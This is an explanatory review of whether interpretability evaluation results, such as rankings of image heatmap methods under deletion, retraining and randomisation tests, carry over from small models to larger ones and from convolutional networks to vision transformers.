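# Do interpretability evaluation results on small models transfer to large ones?

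## What is being transferred, and how transfer is measured

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its explanations include heatmaps over the pixels of a photograph, importance scores for the words of a sentence, maps of the internal parts that carry out a task, and detectors that read a property such as dishonesty off a model's internal state. Different methods often explain the same output differently, so researchers also run tests to find out which explanations to trust. Most of those tests use small models, but the models people rely on are much larger, sometimes by a factor of a thousand or more. Whether results from small models hold for large ones is an empirical question.

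### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the outputs fit the training data, and afterwards they stay fixed. A model's size is its number of parameters, written with M for million or B for billion. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. The network computes them in layers, each using the activations of earlier layers.

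Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, slide small filters across a picture. Filters in early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger shapes. Many tests of heatmaps use ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25M parameters.

Transformers underlie today's language models and many vision models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or patches of an image) and keeps a list of activations for each one. Every layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. Each head spreads a fixed total weight over the tokens, and these weights show which tokens it draws information from.

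### Why the tests run on small models

Interpretability methods are evaluated on small models mainly because of the compute required. Some tests involve training a network many times, which nobody does with a leading language model just to rank explanation methods. One test of heatmaps deletes the pixels that a method scores highest from every picture in a dataset, then trains a new network on what remains. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, ran it on 18 methods and three image collections, training five new ResNet-50 networks for every modified dataset. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), the same test called for 120 trainings, covering eight methods at five deletion levels with three runs of each. That was too many for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs,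 so the paper used a small network and CIFAR-10, whose pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels.

Testing explanations of a model's internals requires a different kind of computation. To learn whether an internal part matters, researchers ablate it, either by setting its activation to zero or by swapping in its activation from another input (activation patching), and rerun the model to see how the output changes. Each part needs its own run, and in a small model researchers can test them all. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron positions for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70B language model.

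For large models, researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if each part changed slightly. These estimates can be far off. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) corrects them with a small sample of exact ablations in models of up to 32B parameters. On single prompts, this reduces the error by up to 26% compared with spending the same computing time checking the largest estimates. A comparison across sizes may therefore use exact measurements for small models and estimates for large ones. The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports exact patching scores for language models of 117M and 0.5B parameters but leaves the cells for the 2B and 8B models blank.

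Another advantage of small models is that researchers sometimes know the right explanation in advance because they built it in. Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset with 16 features, of which exactly four carried information. Other teams plant a known circuit in a toy transformer. In an early attempt, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), researchers generated images by rule so that they would know the correct heatmap, but they could do this only for very simple networks. The results were a poor guide to how the same methods behaved on more complex models and data.

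### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Most of these tests are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that persuades the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst case. They argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgment, because people who could tell that an explanation was right would not need it. They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary across models and tasks, and on that view nobody should assume that it transfers.

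Since no one can observe a model's "reasoning" directly, every test is a proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. The commonest proxy for attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its contribution to the output, is the deletion test. It goes like this:

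1. Run the model on an input and record the probability it assigns to its answer.
2. Score every pixel or word with the attribution method and sort them.
3. Replace the highest-scoring part with something neutral, such as the average colour of the dataset or a blank token.
4. Run the model again and record how far the probability has fallen.
5. Go on down the list until a chosen share of the input is gone, then average the falls over all steps and all inputs.

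Write f(x₀) for the probability on the intact input and f(xₖ) for the probability after k deletions. The version that Tomsett and colleagues used, with L deletions in all, is then, for one image,

score = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ ( f(x₀) − f(xₖ) ), summed over k = 1, …, L.

When the most relevant parts are deleted first, a good method produces a steep fall in the output and a high score. The test can also delete the least relevant parts first, in which case a good method should leave the output almost unchanged, so a low score is better. The related insertion test starts from a blank image and puts pixels back. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the k highest-scoring pixels out of d leaves the same picture as deleting the d − k lowest, so insertion is equivalent to least-relevant-first deletion in reverse. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes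 the insertion and deletion tests as widely used for judging heatmaps. Researchers who work on text use equivalent tests, in which they remove the top-scoring words or keep only those.

On a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Tomsett and colleagues found that the two deletion orders gave opposite rankings of the methods, although one would expect them to agree on which is best. Deleting the least relevant pixels first favoured a plain edge detector, which does not use the network at all. The detector gives low scores to flat areas of colour, and painting a flat area with the average colour destroys little of the information needed to classify the image.

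A worse problem affects both orders. A photograph with most of its pixels greyed out looks like nothing in the training data, so a change in the output may come from the missing information or from the unfamiliarity of the image. Hooker and colleagues separated these two causes on ImageNet. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after 90% of the pixels were replaced at random. Networks trained from scratch on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there and the drop came mainly from unfamiliarity.

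Their experiment on artificial data shows how misleading it can be to skip retraining. They ranked the 16 features in reverse order of their known importance, so that the useless ones were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, which made the worst possible ranking look informative. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

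Retraining takes extra compute, and it also produces a different network from the one whose output needed explaining. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, instead mixed damaged copies of the inputs into the original training, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text datasets. They argue that a model's response to inputs outside its training data depends heavily on the random seed and on design choices, which explanations are not meant to reflect. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, count an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effect of an intervention and training has covered that kind of intervention.

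Two models of different sizes may respond differently to the grey pixels or blank tokens used in a deletion test. If the ranking of methods changes between the models, the methods' relative quality may have changed, or the test may be measuring something different on the larger model.

### Probes and their scores

A linear probe is simpler. It multiplies each of the activations h at some layer by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant: score = w·h + b. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples, such as lies and true statements, without changing the model. If the score separates new lies from new truths, the activations contain the relevant information. The model may not use that information, though. Madsen and colleagues stress that a probe can be perfectly accurate about a feature that plays no part in the model's prediction.

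AUROC, one of two numbers commonly used to summarise such a detector, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two true statements score 0.5 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and a true statement, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases at a chosen cut-off. Guessing again gives 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, the probe in the example correctly classifies both lies and one of the two truths, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Plain accuracy overstates a detector's performance when lies are rare. If 5% of statements are lies, a detector that never flags a statement has an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

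AUROC and balanced accuracy can diverge when a probe is used in new conditions. If all four scores rise by 0.3, their order doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.75, but every statement now lies above the cut-off and the balanced accuracy drops to 0.5. A probe can thus rank statements as well as before but lose its calibration, and a study that reports only one of the two figures may hide this.

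### A ranking, a finding or a trend

Three different things might carry over from small models to large ones, and authors do not always say which they have in mind.

One result that might transfer is a ranking of methods. It transfers if the order from best to worst is the same, or nearly the same, on another model. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) ranked eight heatmap methods on several convolutional networks and found strong agreement between networks in only 2 of 18 comparisons.

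Another thing that may transfer is a finding about a single method or mechanism. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that put their weight on the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of language models that share one training recipe. The study covered four sizes from 14M to 410M, with nine copies of each size that differed in their random seed. The timing transferred across sizes, with such heads appearing after roughly 2 billion tokens of training in all four. Their location hardly transferred, and the layer varied even among copies of the 14M model. Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns alone, so their role in the models' predictions remains untested.

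The last thing that can transfer is a trend with size, which is a claim about a whole series of models. In the same Pythia models, the larger ones developed these heads somewhat earlier, and the weight on the preceding token rose more steeply and peaked higher. This difference between small and large models is the result itself, not a failure of transfer. The trend transfers if its slope holds beyond the sizes used to measure it. Madsen and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation on language models they trained to route predictions through labelled concepts. They used smaller runs to predict four interpretability measures of their 8B model, and three of the predictions were close. Their trend follows training compute, which combines model size with the amount of data.

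A ranking of methods can transfer from a small model to a larger one even when the scores do not. For example, every method's faithfulness score might be halved in the larger model, leaving their order unchanged. The small-model ranking would still be good enough for someone choosing a method, but an auditor who relied on the small-model scores would think each method was twice as faithful as it is.

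### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure of agreement between rankings is the Spearman correlation, written ρ. For n methods without ties, take the difference d between each method's two ranks, square it, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n (n² − 1) ).

Identical orders give ρ = 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and reversed orders give −1. If four methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on a small model and 2, 1, 4, 3 on a large one, each difference in rank is 1 or −1, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (4 × 15) = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Duan and colleagues call a correlation above 0.8 strong and one below 0.6 weak, so this example is at the bottom of their middle range.

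A rank correlation of 0.6 means very little when only four methods are compared. Four items have 24 possible orders, and five of them correlate at 0.6 or better with any given order, so a random order would reach that figure about one time in five.

Close scores can also lower ρ when little has changed. If the four methods score 0.71, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.49 on the small model, and 0.70, 0.71, 0.49 and 0.50 on the large one, ρ is only 0.6. Yet no score has moved by more than 0.01, a change that another random seed or sample of test inputs could easily produce, and the difference that matters, the gap of about 0.2 between the better pair and the worse pair, has transferred. Such near-ties occur in practice. On one much-studied task with GPT-2 Small, five of the circuit-finding methods that Mueller and colleagues compared have errors of 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.75 for a random circuit, so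 the order of those five carries almost no information.

Rankings can also be unstable within one model. Tomsett and colleagues measured how consistently deletion tests rank heatmap methods from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The highest value they found was 0.48, and values under 0.65 are commonly considered unreliable. Their averages over 10,000 images were still stable. Averages over a few hundred inputs are less dependable, so researchers working with that few need to measure how much results differ between two samples, or between two training runs at the same model size, before attributing a difference to model size. Rankings also vary with the faithfulness measure, and a method at the top on one measure is often at the bottom on another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends reporting several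 measures together and showing where they disagree.

### What changes along with size

Few comparisons between small and large models vary only size. The four language models in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues are GPT-2 Small (117M), Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, which come from four developers and have different architectures and training data. They also differ in ability, and the larger model is not always better. GPT-2 Small gets 6% of simple multiple-choice questions right and Llama gets 92%, but on a task that asks for the right name at the end of a sentence, GPT-2 Small gets 92% and Llama 71%. When a model cannot solve a task, there is little to explain about how it solves it, so a method may look worse on GPT-2 Small for reasons unrelated to the model's size.

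The main things that tend to change with model size are architecture, training data, ability at the task and the number of layers. The number of layers matters most for claims about location, because layer 6 is the middle of a 12-layer model but an early stage of a 48-layer one. Trott therefore distinguishes absolute from relative position. The random starting parameters also differ, even between models that are otherwise alike.

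A comparison within one model family, such as Pythia or Qwen2.5, removes much of this. The models share a general architecture and a training recipe, and the Pythia models also share their training data, about 300 billion tokens. If a family includes several copies of each size, researchers can check whether results differ more between sizes than between copies. Ability and depth still tend to increase with size within a family. Researchers can limit the effect of ability by keeping only the examples that a model answers correctly, as Mueller and colleagues do in one half of their benchmark, but the remaining examples may then differ between models. A result from one family is evidence only about that family's recipe until someone repeats it on another.

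## Rankings of image heatmaps across convolutional networks

Several teams have run nearly the same heatmap tests on different convolutional networks, so their rankings can be compared. Hardly any team tested two sizes of the same network family, so most of the evidence is about transfer between networks that differ in other ways besides size.

### What the methods compute

Most heatmap methods start from the gradient of f(x), the network's score for its chosen class, with respect to each pixel value xᵢ.

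- **Gradient**, or saliency, is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as the pixel changes.
- **Input×Gradient** multiplies that rate by the pixel's own value: xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.
- **Integrated Gradients** starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.
- **LRP** (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output score back through the layers. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions: Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ + ε) ] · Rⱼ. Here a is an activation, w a weight, b a constant and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

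Guided Backprop, which also appears in most of the tests, computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero while passing it back through the layers.

Some of these methods give identical results on certain networks. On a linear model f = w·x with a black baseline, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients both return wᵢxᵢ. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that LRP also reduces to Input×Gradient in networks that have no constants b and use only ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. How much the methods differ thus depends on the network's architecture, and changing the architecture can change their ranking even if the size stays the same.

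### Deleting pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues named their retraining test on ResNet-50 ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The photographs came from ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). A low accuracy after retraining counts in a method's favour, because it means that the remaining pixels could not make up for the deleted ones. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, after deletion of the 90% of pixels that each method scored highest:

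| Method | Birdsnap | Food-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of pixels | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| Guided Backprop | 59.8 | 75.7 | 70.4 |
| VarGrad on gradient | 9.2 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| VarGrad on Guided Backprop | 5.2 | 23.9 | 14.9 |

All three single heatmaps did worse than a random choice of pixels. VarGrad did far better. It computes 15 heatmaps from noisy copies of the image and scores each pixel by the variance of its 15 values. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the noisy heatmaps, also did well. Plain SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps without squaring them, and in most cases it was no better than a single heatmap.

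The finer order depends on the image dataset. Guided Backprop was the best of the three single methods on Food-101 and the worst on ImageNet. The broad order was similar across the three datasets. When the VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared versions of each single method are included, for nine methods in total, their accuracies at 90% deletion give rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93 between datasets. Most of that agreement comes from the large gap between the three single methods and the other six.

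Single heatmaps also did poorly in tests on CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), retrained accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop were removed. Integrated Gradients also did poorly in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*. Two pruning-based methods did best there, along with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer.

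### Filling pixels in

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a flaw in how ROAR deletes pixels. Filling the gaps with one fixed colour leaves their outline visible, and the outline can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. Deleting the pixels that a good heatmap highlights leaves a hole on the object's side, and a retrained network can read the answer from the hole's position. Accuracy stays high, so the good heatmap gets a bad score. To test how much the outlines reveal in practice, they trained a ResNet-18 on only the outlines of deleted regions from CIFAR-10 pictures. With outlines from one heatmap method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% on whole pictures.

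Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Neighbours that share an edge with the pixel each have a weight of 1/6, and diagonal neighbours each have a weight of 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing values together. The resulting image looks more like an ordinary photograph, which makes the missing pixels harder to spot and reduces the need for retraining.

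This worked well on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 for eight methods, namely Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone and in three noise-averaged versions. Rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and at 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Without retraining, the correlation between rankings from the two deletion orders rose from 0.01 to 0.58.

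Rong and colleagues then trained more than 1,000 ResNet-50 networks on Food-101. Rankings with and without retraining still agreed, with a correlation of 0.81 in either deletion order. But the two deletion orders no longer agreed with each other. Without retraining, their correlation was −0.03, lower than the 0.32 obtained with a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves lie very close together on Food-101, so small differences change the ranking. The dataset and image resolution changed along with the network, so the larger network may not be the cause, but testing only the small network would have made ROAD look more consistent than it is.

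Their experiments also include plain ROAR on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, and the results conflict with those on ResNet-50 and ImageNet. On the small network, Integrated Gradients ranked first, followed by its VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and SmoothGrad versions. On ResNet-50, accuracy after 50% deletion was 72.0% for Integrated Gradients, 57.5% for its VarGrad version and 58.3% for its SmoothGrad-Squared version. Lower accuracy is better in this test, so choosing the top method on the small network would have meant passing over two that did much better on the large one.

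ROAR and ROAD also favour blurred heatmaps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), and changing the network does not remove this weakness. Consistent with this, one method in the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* trailed Grad-CAM slightly until the researchers smoothed its heatmaps, after which it performed about as well. Some of the differences in these rankings may therefore reflect smoothness more than faithfulness.

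### Eight methods on six networks

Duan and colleagues built the benchmark Meta-Rank to measure how far such rankings agree. It covers the four methods defined above, plus Guided Backprop, DeepLift, Deconvolution and Guided Grad-CAM. DeepLift compares activations with those for a reference image, Deconvolution projects activations back onto the pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backprop by the coarse Grad-CAM map. The networks are ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Inception-v4, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B2 and DenseNet-121. The benchmark leaves out transformers because most of the methods were designed for convolutional networks. The datasets are Food-101, ImageNet, NWPU-RESISC45 (aerial and satellite images) and Places-365 (scenes).

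Not every network ran on every dataset, which left 13 network-dataset pairs. Each pair went through the deletion test in both orders, without retraining, for a total of 26 cases. In each case, the eight methods are ranked by the area under the accuracy curve. The correlation analysis uses the nine pairs that combine ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19 with the satellite, food and ImageNet pictures.

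| What differs between the two rankings | Comparisons | Correlation above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Deletion order | 9 | 0 |

The bar of 0.8 is a high one for eight methods. Two random orders of eight would clear it only about one time in a hundred, so a pair of rankings can miss it and still have a good deal in common. For someone choosing a method, though, the individual reversals matter more than the average correlation, and some of them are large:

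- With ImageNet pictures and the most relevant pixels deleted first, LRP was the worst method on Inception-v4 but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19.
- Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM were about equal on ResNet-18 with food pictures and far apart on VGG-19 with the same pictures.
- On VGG-19, Guided Backprop was among the strong methods for ImageNet and third from the bottom for food.

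Network size does not explain LRP's uneven results. LRP did badly on Inception-v4, which has about 43M parameters in its standard version, but better on both the smaller ResNet-18 (about 12M) and the larger VGG-19 (about 144M). Both of the strong correlations between networks are between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on food pictures, one for each deletion order. On ImageNet, LRP ranks differently on these two networks, so rankings that are similar across a pair of networks on one dataset may not be similar on another.

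Differences in ability are also an unlikely explanation, at least for the satellite images. Duan and colleagues report similar accuracies on those images (89.2% for ResNet-18, 88.6% for Inception-v4 and 87.2% for VGG-19), yet none of the comparisons between these networks reached 0.8. Architecture is therefore the most likely cause, although a study with one trained copy of each network cannot rule out chance differences between training runs.

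Meta-Rank checks whether rankings are stable within a training run. For ResNet-18 on the satellite images, the ranking at the end of training, after 200 passes through the data, was almost the same as after 100 or 150 passes, and differed only slightly more from the ranking after 50. Rankings were also stable for two other combinations of network and dataset, so the test does not return a new random order each time. But checkpoints from one run share most of their training history, and two copies trained from different random starting points might agree less.

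Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD on four of their cases, ResNet-18 with satellite images and Inception-v4 with food pictures, each in both deletion orders. No two of the four rankings correlated strongly. On Inception-v4, LRP came first in one deletion order and last in the other. For several methods, including Integrated Gradients, accuracy fell faster when the supposedly least relevant pixels were deleted first, which is the opposite of what should happen. ROAD's speed did not carry over to these larger pictures either. Its running time rose steeply with the share of deleted pixels and reached hours.

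### One family, two sizes

The benchmark includes only one comparison of two sizes within a family, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Places-365. It would be the most direct evidence on size in the study, but it is not among the 18 comparisons between networks. The appendix has deletion curves and bar charts for both networks, but no rank correlation or discussion of the pair.

The appendix reports accuracies of 53.7% for ResNet-18 and 54.8% for ResNet-50. Since these are so close, comparing the two networks would be a good way to isolate the effect of size. The comparison would still be imperfect because ResNet-50 stacks three-layer blocks that narrow in the middle, while ResNet-18 uses a simpler design. Meta-Rank doesn't publish a figure for the agreement between the two, so it supports conclusions about transfer between architectures but not about the effect of size.

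### A pooled leaderboard

Because no single ranking holds everywhere, Duan and colleagues combine all 26 into one. For every pair of methods p and q, they compute P, the share of cases in which p beats q, and convert it to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). A method that wins half the cases against another gets 0, and one that wins three quarters gets about 1.1. They then look for one score κ per method such that κₚ − κ_q matches the log-odds for every pair. Eight methods give 28 equations but only seven independent score differences, so in general the scores can only match the log-odds approximately.

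| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLift | 1.08 |
| Gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided Backprop | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The gap between the top two methods, converted to a probability using natural logarithms, means that Input×Gradient beats Integrated Gradients in about 56% of cases, which is close to a tie. Input×Gradient beats the plain gradient in about 91% of cases.

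Those percentages describe the pool, and they would also predict the result on a new network if it were like a random draw from that pool. But the mix is lopsided. ResNet-18 accounts for 8 of the 26 cases, while ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B2 and DenseNet-121 account for 2 each, and 10 cases use satellite images. A different mix could produce a different leaderboard, and Duan and colleagues did not hold out a network to test whether the scores predict its ranking.

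The ROAR results allow a rough check of this kind, since Hooker and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on three datasets and the pool includes none of those combinations. The leaderboard implies that Integrated Gradients should beat the plain gradient about 89% of the time. When the highest-scoring pixels were deleted, the plain gradient did better at all five deletion levels on all three datasets. When those pixels were kept and the others deleted, Integrated Gradients did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The failure when the highest-scoring pixels were deleted could be due to retraining as easily as to the change of network, so it is weak evidence against the leaderboard. Still, there is no evidence that a method that wins in the pool will also win on a network outside it.

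### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that deletes no pixels. It asks only whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned:

1. Compute the heatmap for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the parameters of the top layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Continue downwards, layer by layer, until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

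A method fails if its heatmap hardly changes when the network's parameters change, because it cannot be explaining what the network learned. Passing is a much weaker result, since a heatmap can change with the parameters and still be wrong about them.

They ran this check on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and on small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothes). Where the results were clear, they agreed across networks. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every architecture and dataset where they were tested. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the check and likewise found that every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responds to randomisation.

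For Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, the result depends on the similarity measure. If the measure ignores sign (whether a pixel counts for or against the class), the heatmaps stay similar to the originals even after several blocks of layers have been randomized, and on Inception v3 the outline of a bird remains visible. If the measure includes sign, the correlation drops to about zero almost immediately. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the pixel values, which reproduces parts of the image in the heatmap.

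This result seems to transfer from very small networks to a much larger one. Adebayo and colleagues show that even a network with one random convolutional layer produces heatmaps that trace edges. They also cite theoretical work in which Guided Backprop partly reconstructs its input. A plausible explanation is that the failure comes from the method's formula combined with convolutional filters, in which case it should appear in convolutional networks of any size.

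Their second check requires training a new network on shuffled labels and comparing it with one trained on true labels. They ran it only on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, so it gives no evidence about whether the results transfer to Inception v3.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer another explanation for the agreement. Because an MNIST picture contains only a digit, a random network may well produce a heatmap that highlights the digit, as a trained network should. Similar heatmaps are then no evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs often have the same property, with one centred object that matches the label. In causal terms, the task influences both the trained network and the test pictures, so it confounds the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose assessing how the heatmap changes across different tasks.

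They built tasks in which a trained network and a random one should respond to different parts of an image. In one task, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, each from a different group of classes. Only the picture from the first group determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for a random one. In another task, a network learned to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and its Guided Backprop heatmap for an intact digit again differed clearly from the random network's.

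So Guided Backprop, which had failed on both small and large networks, passed once the task changed. The evidence is example heatmaps rather than similarity scores over a large test set, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop ignores the network's parameters. They do not show that it is as faithful as the plain gradient, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to distinguish the two methods.

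Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) criticise the top-down form of the check in particular, in a study that Duan and colleagues list as using VGG-16 and ResNet-34 on ImageNet. One problem with working from the top down is that the lower layers stay as trained until the last steps, so a heatmap that keeps part of its shape halfway through may reflect layers that still work normally. This cannot explain the Guided Backprop result on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the heatmap barely changes even when every layer is random. The objection about the task is more convincing for that result. It also limits what the agreement between the MNIST networks and Inception v3 can prove, because the networks differ greatly in size but their test pictures share the property that may have produced the result.

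## Image heatmaps from convolutional networks to vision transformers

Duan and colleagues left transformers out of Meta-Rank, their benchmark of heatmap rankings, but two other benchmarks include them. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) found that most methods rank about the same on convolutional networks and transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. These findings are more compatible than they seem, because the same small group of methods accounts for most of the changes in rank in both studies.

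### Eight networks and thirteen methods

In the original vision transformer, every patch of the picture can draw information from every other patch, and an extra class token collects what the network needs for its answer. Later designs restrict or replace this global attention, mostly to save computation. Nishankar and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and seven networks from the transformer line, with about 9M to 88M parameters:

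- **ViT-B/16** is the original design, with global attention.
- **Swin-B** computes attention inside small windows that shift from layer to layer.
- **PVT-v2-B2** shrinks the set of patches that the others attend to.
- **MaxViT-S** combines attention inside local blocks with attention across a sparse grid that spans the picture.
- **MobileViT-v2** mixes convolutions with attention.
- **EfficientViT-B1** and **EfficientViT-B2** use linear attention, which drops the softmax (the step that turns raw attention scores into weights adding up to 1) for a cheaper formula.

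Six of the 13 methods work from gradients: the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, and GradientSHAP, which is related to Integrated Gradients. Three others use only the network's inputs and outputs. Occlusion slides a blank patch across the picture and records how far the score drops. RISE hides random parts of the picture many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the score the network gives the masked picture. LIME changes regions of the picture and fits a linear model to the network's responses. The remaining four, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, attention rollout and AttnLRP, use the network's internal activations or attention weights. Attention rollout and AttnLRP work only on ViT-B/16, which leaves 11 methods for comparing networks.

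The main comparison uses the pointing game. ImageNet-S provides photographs with the object's exact outline, and the test draws the smallest rectangle that contains it. A heatmap scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel falls inside the rectangle, and a method's score is its share of hits. This measures location, which is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap should highlight the water rather than the boat.

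These are the scores of five of the methods:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
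| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

A random point scores about 0.61, so Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2 and Grad-CAM++ on three of the networks do worse than chance. The mean rank correlation over all pairs of networks is 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), compared with 0.00 for shuffled rankings, so the rankings do transfer, but only weakly. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is only 0.17.

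The low average correlation comes largely from the two CAM methods failing on the two EfficientViT networks. Grad-CAM++'s failure on ViT-B/16 also contributes. Excluding the two CAM methods raises the mean correlation, calculated from the published scores, to about 0.60, and raises the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 from 0.17 to 0.87. Keeping all 11 methods but excluding the two EfficientViT networks raises the mean to about 0.63.

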